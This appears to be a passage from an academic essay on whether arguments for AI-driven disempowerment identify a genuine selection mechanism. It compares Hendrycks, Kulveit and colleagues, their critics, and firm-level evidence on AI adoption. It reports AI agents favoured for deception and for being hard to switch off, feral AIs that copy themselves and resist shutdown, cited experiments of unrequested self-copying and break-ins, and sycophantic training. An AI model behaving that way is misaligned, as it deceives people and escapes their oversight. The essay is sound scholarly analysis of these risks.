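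In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) predicts that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI agents that deceive people and gain power at their expense. (An agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision.) In *Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in one role after another.

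Elster's demand for a feedback loop applies to some claims in these two papers, but many have a different form.

### Three forms of argument

In the simplest arguments, people adopt AI for their own reasons and the combined result harms them. Hendrycks imagines a company whose staff check an AI system's work carefully at first. After months or years in which it needs no correction, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency". *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that see human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and "rationally optimize it away". Most of Kulveit and colleagues' discussion of jobs also has this form. An employer replaces a clerk because software costs less. The clerk then has less money to spend, so companies have less reason to make what he wants, although nobody intended this.

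These arguments give ordinary causal explanations of an unintended result, like Elster's story of the depositors who bring down their bank. The loss of human influence is a side effect and doesn't help explain why the employer bought the software, so the explanation needs no feedback loop. A critic can still ask whether managers really find checking so burdensome, and whether their separate decisions together cause a loss of control.

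Other arguments say that institutions that rely on AI will outlast those that don't. According to Hendrycks, companies and countries that resist handing decisions to AI "will simply be outcompeted". Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to be at a disadvantage against firms that give it up. This answers an obvious objection to the simpler argument, that people could change their minds. Bank managers who regret replacing their loan officers with AI can't do much about it if rehiring them would bankrupt the bank. But these arguments claim that reliance on AI spreads because it helps the institutions that have it, so they need a selection process to explain how it spreads.

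The arguments closest to Cohen's treat economies or states as systems that serve their own growth. Kulveit and colleagues say that such systems have often suited human preferences because of their "reliance on human participation to function". On this view, states educated and protected their citizens because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and they will have less reason to do so when machines can do the work and the fighting. This closely resembles Cohen's account of fettering. Good treatment of citizens takes the place of relations of production, and it lasts only while it makes a state richer and stronger.

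This is a claim about the past as well as the future, so historians can test it. In 1918, after conscripting millions of men, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women over 30. Ministers may have expected to need a loyal population in the next war. States that ignored their citizens may have tended to lose wars. Or workers and women may have won the vote because they had organised and could cause trouble.

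These explanations lead to different forecasts. If governments look after people only for the revenue and soldiers they provide, that support should fall as machines replace workers and soldiers. But if people keep their rights because they can vote and go to court, those who no longer work might keep them too. Pensioners, for example, produce little, yet governments spend a great deal on them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken voting as well. That may be true, but then their forecast depends on what happens to voting and not just on whether the state needs labour.

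One can often restate a claim about a system that serves itself in one of the other two forms. "The economy will grow at people's expense" may mean that many owners will seek higher profits, with bad results for most people. Elster made the same point about Marxists who wrote of what "capital" needs. If the sentence about the economy instead means that growth will continue in this direction even when the owners would prefer otherwise, it is a claim about selection.

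### What would be selected

The two papers contain at least five claims about selection, with different units:

| Claim | Units | Advantage | How it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks on institutions | Companies and countries | Cheaper and faster decisions | Those that delegate expand, and others copy them |
| Hendrycks on AI | AI agents and their designs | Being useful, seeming useful, or being hard to switch off | People or other agents copy and adapt them |
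| Kulveit and colleagues on firms | Firms | Lower costs with less human oversight | Market share, and pressure on rivals to follow |
| Kulveit and colleagues on states | States | Wealth and force that depend less on citizens | Rivalry between states |
| Kulveit and colleagues on culture | Ideas, stories and habits | Appeal to the people or AI systems that pass them on | Copying by both |

For firms, both papers describe a plausible advantage and a familiar way for it to spread. They don't estimate how large the advantage is or how many firms would fail without it. If one insurer spends 2 per cent of its revenue on having a person review every claim its software rejects, a rival that skips the review can charge less. But the first insurer does better if the reviews prevent mistakes and lawsuits that would cost it 3 per cent. As AI systems make fewer mistakes, the reviews will prevent less,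 so the argument is likely to become stronger.

The claims about states share the weaknesses of Dafoe's and Carling's theories because states are few and seldom disappear. The claims about culture, by contrast, concern ideas, which are numerous and spread fast. But it is hard to say which differences between ideas help them spread, or whether a story that AI systems repeat to one another will affect people.

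Hendrycks develops the claim about AI agents in the most detail. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI agents will meet all three because different companies will adapt agents to different tasks, developers will build new agents from old ones, and customers will prefer some to others. He adds that AI agents could evolve quickly, since many generations of software could pass in the time it takes to raise one child.

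If these conditions hold, selection will occur, but it need not favour dangerous traits. Hendrycks expects it to favour agents with weaker rules. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so he thinks it will generally do better. Whether it does depends on how often it gets caught and what happens then. Volkswagen, one of his own examples of deception, designed software to make its cars seem cleaner in emissions tests. The software helped sell cars for several years, then cost the company more than 30 billion euros.

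Hendrycks's best example of a feedback loop involves two AI systems, one easy to turn off and one closely integrated into a company's daily work. The company is much more likely to turn off the first, so after some years the systems still running will tend to be the ones that are hard to remove, even if nobody wanted this. This is a real feedback loop, and it comes close to meeting Elster's conditions. But it explains why a system persists where it is already in use, and Hendrycks's argument also requires such systems to spread. Many banks still run programs from the 1970s because replacing them would be risky and expensive, but a new bank wouldn't choose to install them.

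### Dogs, pugs and wild software

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But people decide which dogs breed, and they have often chosen gentle and obedient ones. Breeders who want fighting dogs get those instead. So the traits that spread depend on who is selecting and what they want, not just on the fact that selection is happening.

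Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are still domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer because it was slow and unreliable, and Microsoft eventually replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as its rival, Chrome. The browsers did compete, but users' preferences explain most of the outcome.

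Competition can also make a technology safer. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for customers. After terrorists blew up a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. So markets can remove careless companies when passengers, courts and regulators punish carelessness. This is less likely when the harm falls on outsiders or builds up slowly. For example, a borrower who gets a cheap loan has little reason to care whether anyone at the bank still understands lending.

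Breeders can also get traits they never wanted. They bred pugs for flat faces, and many pugs have trouble breathing as a result. Hendrycks describes a similar problem in AI training. People reward answers they believe are true, so when they are mistaken, they reward a system for agreeing with them. This can happen even if the system has no selfish aim. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures.

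These are good reasons to worry, but they involve by-products of selection. Pugs' breathing trouble isn't explained by any benefit it brings, and breeders could select against it once they noticed it. Hendrycks makes the stronger claim that selfishness itself would help AI agents spread.

Boudry and Friederich accept that claim for one situation. If AI systems "go feral", meaning they copy themselves without human control and compete for computing power and money, selection could favour the ones that best resist being switched off. Boudry notes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which they don't. The two sides disagree about how close ecosystem scenarios are. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems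 copied themselves without an explicit request, and others in which they broke into computers to copy themselves.

Selection requires variation as well as self-copying, and Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses multiply without any source of variation. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore ask for a measurable way to tell when an AI deployment can evolve enough to need special controls. Critics made much the same request of Marx's theory, but researchers can run experiments on software, an option historians of feudalism don't have.

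### Forecasts and explanations

Cohen and Elster argued about how to explain past events, whereas these papers make forecasts. A forecast may seem to need less support, because a sailor who knows nothing about air pressure can still use a barometer to predict bad weather.

However, the sailor relies on his barometer because it fell before many earlier storms. If he carries it up a mountain, it will fall even in fine weather, and he will be misled unless he knows how it works. Cohen could at least hope to test a consequence law on past societies, but nobody has yet seen an economy in which machines do nearly all the work, so forecasts about one have no such record to rest on. In this respect the writers on AI need a mechanism more than Cohen did.

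People who argue that AI poses structural risks can assemble a mechanism partly from familiar pieces. Employers have replaced workers with cheaper machines for centuries, and unprofitable companies have gone bankrupt for just as long. But it is uncertain how these pieces will combine. Elster himself thought, in *A Plea for Mechanisms* (1998), that mechanisms often let us explain an event afterwards without letting us predict it. For example, some children of alcoholics drink heavily and others never drink, and there is a plausible mechanism for each outcome. Similarly, people who lose work to AI might become dependent on the companies that own it, or they might vote to restrict those companies.

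However, a warning about risk can be justified even if the outcome is unlikely. A historian who says that competition spread capitalism has to show that it probably did, but an engineer who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a dam will burst should tell the people below it to leave. Suppose there is a one in four chance that competition will force most large companies to give up human oversight and, if that happens, a one in five chance that people will never regain it. The chance of a permanent loss is then 5 per cent, which would be alarming.

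The result depends on where these numbers come from. If the first were one in 400, the combined chance would be 0.05 per cent. A detailed account of the selection process is one of the few things that could help us judge which figure is closer to the truth. So the demand for a mechanism still applies under the lower standard of proof, although under that standard incomplete evidence for one can justify concern.

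Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They go further and argue that when society could collapse, we should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

This is a strong argument for research, monitoring and other cheap precautions. It helps less in choosing between expensive ones, because whether a measure is cost-effective depends on the mechanism. If managers drop human oversight because they find it tedious, a national law requiring it might be enough. But if foreign competition forces them to drop it, the law may only send their business abroad, and countries would have to agree on a common rule.

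### Resistance and conflict

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises stories of gradual AI catastrophe for a different omission. He examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. In his view, both papers include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would limit it, and they treat people as onlookers even though people have often organised and fought when faced with disruptive technology.

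His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the Swing rioters, farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines from 1830. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. The Swing riots may have had a longer effect, since the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the riots kept threshing machines out of many districts for years. He also mentions the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. Jedlička expects that AI could eventually divide societies into people who depend on it for their living and people it has displaced.

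Jedlička also objects that these scenarios assume AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. He contrasts the loosely regulated American industry with the European Union, which has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers, and with China, where the Communist Party can control both the technology and what people say about it. He expects AI to spread at different speeds in these places and to have different effects.

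Jedlička's objection differs from Elster's, although both men ask for mechanisms. In the example of the banks, Elster would ask how the profitability of automated lending makes it spread. A good answer might be that banks which use it charge less and win customers. Jedlička would ask what happens when the dismissed loan officers strike, or when parliament gives every borrower the right to a human decision. Someone who answered Elster completely could still be wrong about the future because something stopped the process. Nor would a detailed account of the strikes and votes necessarily give any reason to think that profitability spread automated lending.

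Jedlička's complaint is closer to Levine and Wright's point that an interest in change doesn't give a class the capacity to bring it about. Jedlička in effect asks why people with an interest in keeping their influence would be unable to defend it.

His claim that Kulveit and colleagues include only reinforcing feedback is too strong. They name voting and consumer choice as ways in which people control the systems around them. When a policy hurts voters and they remove the government, their response is feedback that holds a danger back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will weaken these controls, so they expect resistance to fail rather than assuming there won't be any. They also ask whether people would notice what was happening and act together to stop it, and answer that companies which profit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence public opinion and the law. And they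 call for new forms of governance, which would be pointless if people could do nothing.

They discuss open revolt much more briefly. As Jedlička observes, they assume that security forces equipped with AI could contain it. There is a serious argument for this assumption. In February 1917 the tsar's soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds they had been ordered to disperse, and the regime fell within days. A government with automated weapons might not depend on its soldiers' obedience. If so, past revolts are a poor guide to future ones, which weakens Jedlička's historical examples.

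But this argument concerns a late stage, when machines can already replace soldiers. People could act much earlier, while employers still need workers and governments still need votes. The outcome depends on whether they object before AI has weakened their means of objecting. Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Jedlička estimates how quickly each would happen, so Jedlička's examples show that resistance is likely but not that it would succeed.

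Jedlička doesn't discuss how differences between countries affect the argument about selection. If every country handed its decisions to AI at the same speed, there would be nothing to select between. Suppose instead that Europe keeps people in charge and America doesn't. If the American economy grows much faster, Europe may come under pressure to follow, as Japan did after 1853. If it grows only slightly faster, or if American companies make more disastrous mistakes, the two could differ for generations. Such differences count against the forecast of a uniform decline, but they also create one of the conditions for the competition that Hendrycks fears.

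Jedlička proposes that the expectation of superhuman AI could transform society before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a supposed point at which AI progress becomes explosive. People who believe that such a point is near may try to stop it or race to reach it first, and either response could change the outcome being forecast. This differs from Cohen's subject, since medieval lords had no theory predicting the end of serfdom to respond to. Jedlička admits that the future might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt interrupts them.

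### What companies gain from AI

Companies are the best place to look for early signs of selection, because they are numerous, differ in how they use AI, and often fail. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) lists several large studies. One links the European Investment Bank's survey of companies in the European Union and the United States to their financial accounts for 2019–2024. It finds that adopting AI raises labour productivity by about 4 per cent, mainly because workers have more capital to work with, and that the gains are concentrated in large firms. Another finds that American companies that invested in AI between 2010 and 2018 grew faster, mostly by developing new products.

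Successful companies may be more likely to adopt AI. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) reports that Calvino and Fontanelli found this in France. Companies that used AI were more productive, but largely because they had already been productive before they adopted it. The exception was companies that developed their own AI rather than buying it from others.

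Other results are less favourable. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that, from 2016 to 2025, large American companies that used AI more heavily did not consistently earn more revenue per employee. It notes that, outside the technology sector, AI may appeal more to companies with less productive staff, which could hide a benefit. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) reports that many companies that invested heavily in AI have not seen matching returns, and that the gains depend on how far a company reorganises its work.

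The most useful official figures come from the US Census Bureau, which collected data on AI in manufacturing for 2017 and 2021. Using these data, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, found that AI at first reduced both productivity and profit, especially in older businesses. Businesses that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster, but this comparison covers only survivors. Managers presumably kept using AI despite the early losses because they expected later gains, so their expectations explain much of its spread so far.

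Evidence about survival itself is scarce. *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (2025) uses AI adoption as one signal to predict which companies will get into financial trouble. It warns that the signal may reflect a company's general approach to risk, so even an accurate prediction wouldn't show that AI had saved a company. A French study listed in *From the firm- to the application-level* found that AI use makes productivity growth more volatile, mainly in companies that buy their AI, and this could matter a good deal for survival. A company that grows by 30 per cent one year and shrinks by 20 per cent the next averages 5 per cent growth a year but is only 4 per cent larger after two years. A company that grows by 4 per cent every year is about 8 per cent larger after two years and is less likely to run out of money.

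A large and lasting advantage for AI users would not establish what Hendrycks and Kulveit and colleagues claim. Most of these studies count a bank as an adopter if its loan officers use AI to summarise documents, and also if it has dismissed its loan officers. The argument about disempowerment holds only if the bank that dismissed its loan officers does better than the bank that kept them.

AI can also spread because companies copy each other, without any of them going out of business. Suppose that companies that let AI make their main decisions produce half of an industry's output, and that they grow by 3 per cent a year and the others by 2 per cent. If no company changes how it makes decisions, the first group will take about 225 years to reach nine tenths of the output. Suppose instead that all companies grow at the same rate and none fails, but each year 5 per cent of the remaining companies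 copy the first group. The first group then reaches nine tenths in just over 31 years.

Companies can quickly copy a rival's advantage if it comes from a product they can also buy. *From the firm- to the application-level* lists a study by Chen and Stratton that used records of 200 million work events and found that companies adopting two commercial AI coding tools had moderate productivity gains with no loss of quality. Know-how spreads too, as *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) shows by tracing how people with AI skills move between companies. An advantage that depends on reorganising a whole company is harder to copy, so selection has more time to work.

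If AI spreads mainly because companies copy each other, we need to know why they copy. They may copy because they see that rivals that use AI earn more, in which case the benefit helps explain the spread. They may also copy because investors expect it or because everyone else seems to be doing it, and then AI could replace human judgment throughout an industry without making any company more profitable.

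Lending would be a good industry in which to distinguish these explanations. European Union law gives people, with some exceptions, a right to human involvement in important automated decisions, including refusals of credit. Researchers could compare the costs, bad loans, market shares and failures of lenders under this rule with those of similar lenders elsewhere. If lenders that had removed people from the decision took business from those that hadn't, mainly for the kinds of loan where removing people cut costs, that would be good evidence of selection. If full automation spread just as fast for loans where it saved nothing, fashion or pressure from investors would be a better explanation.
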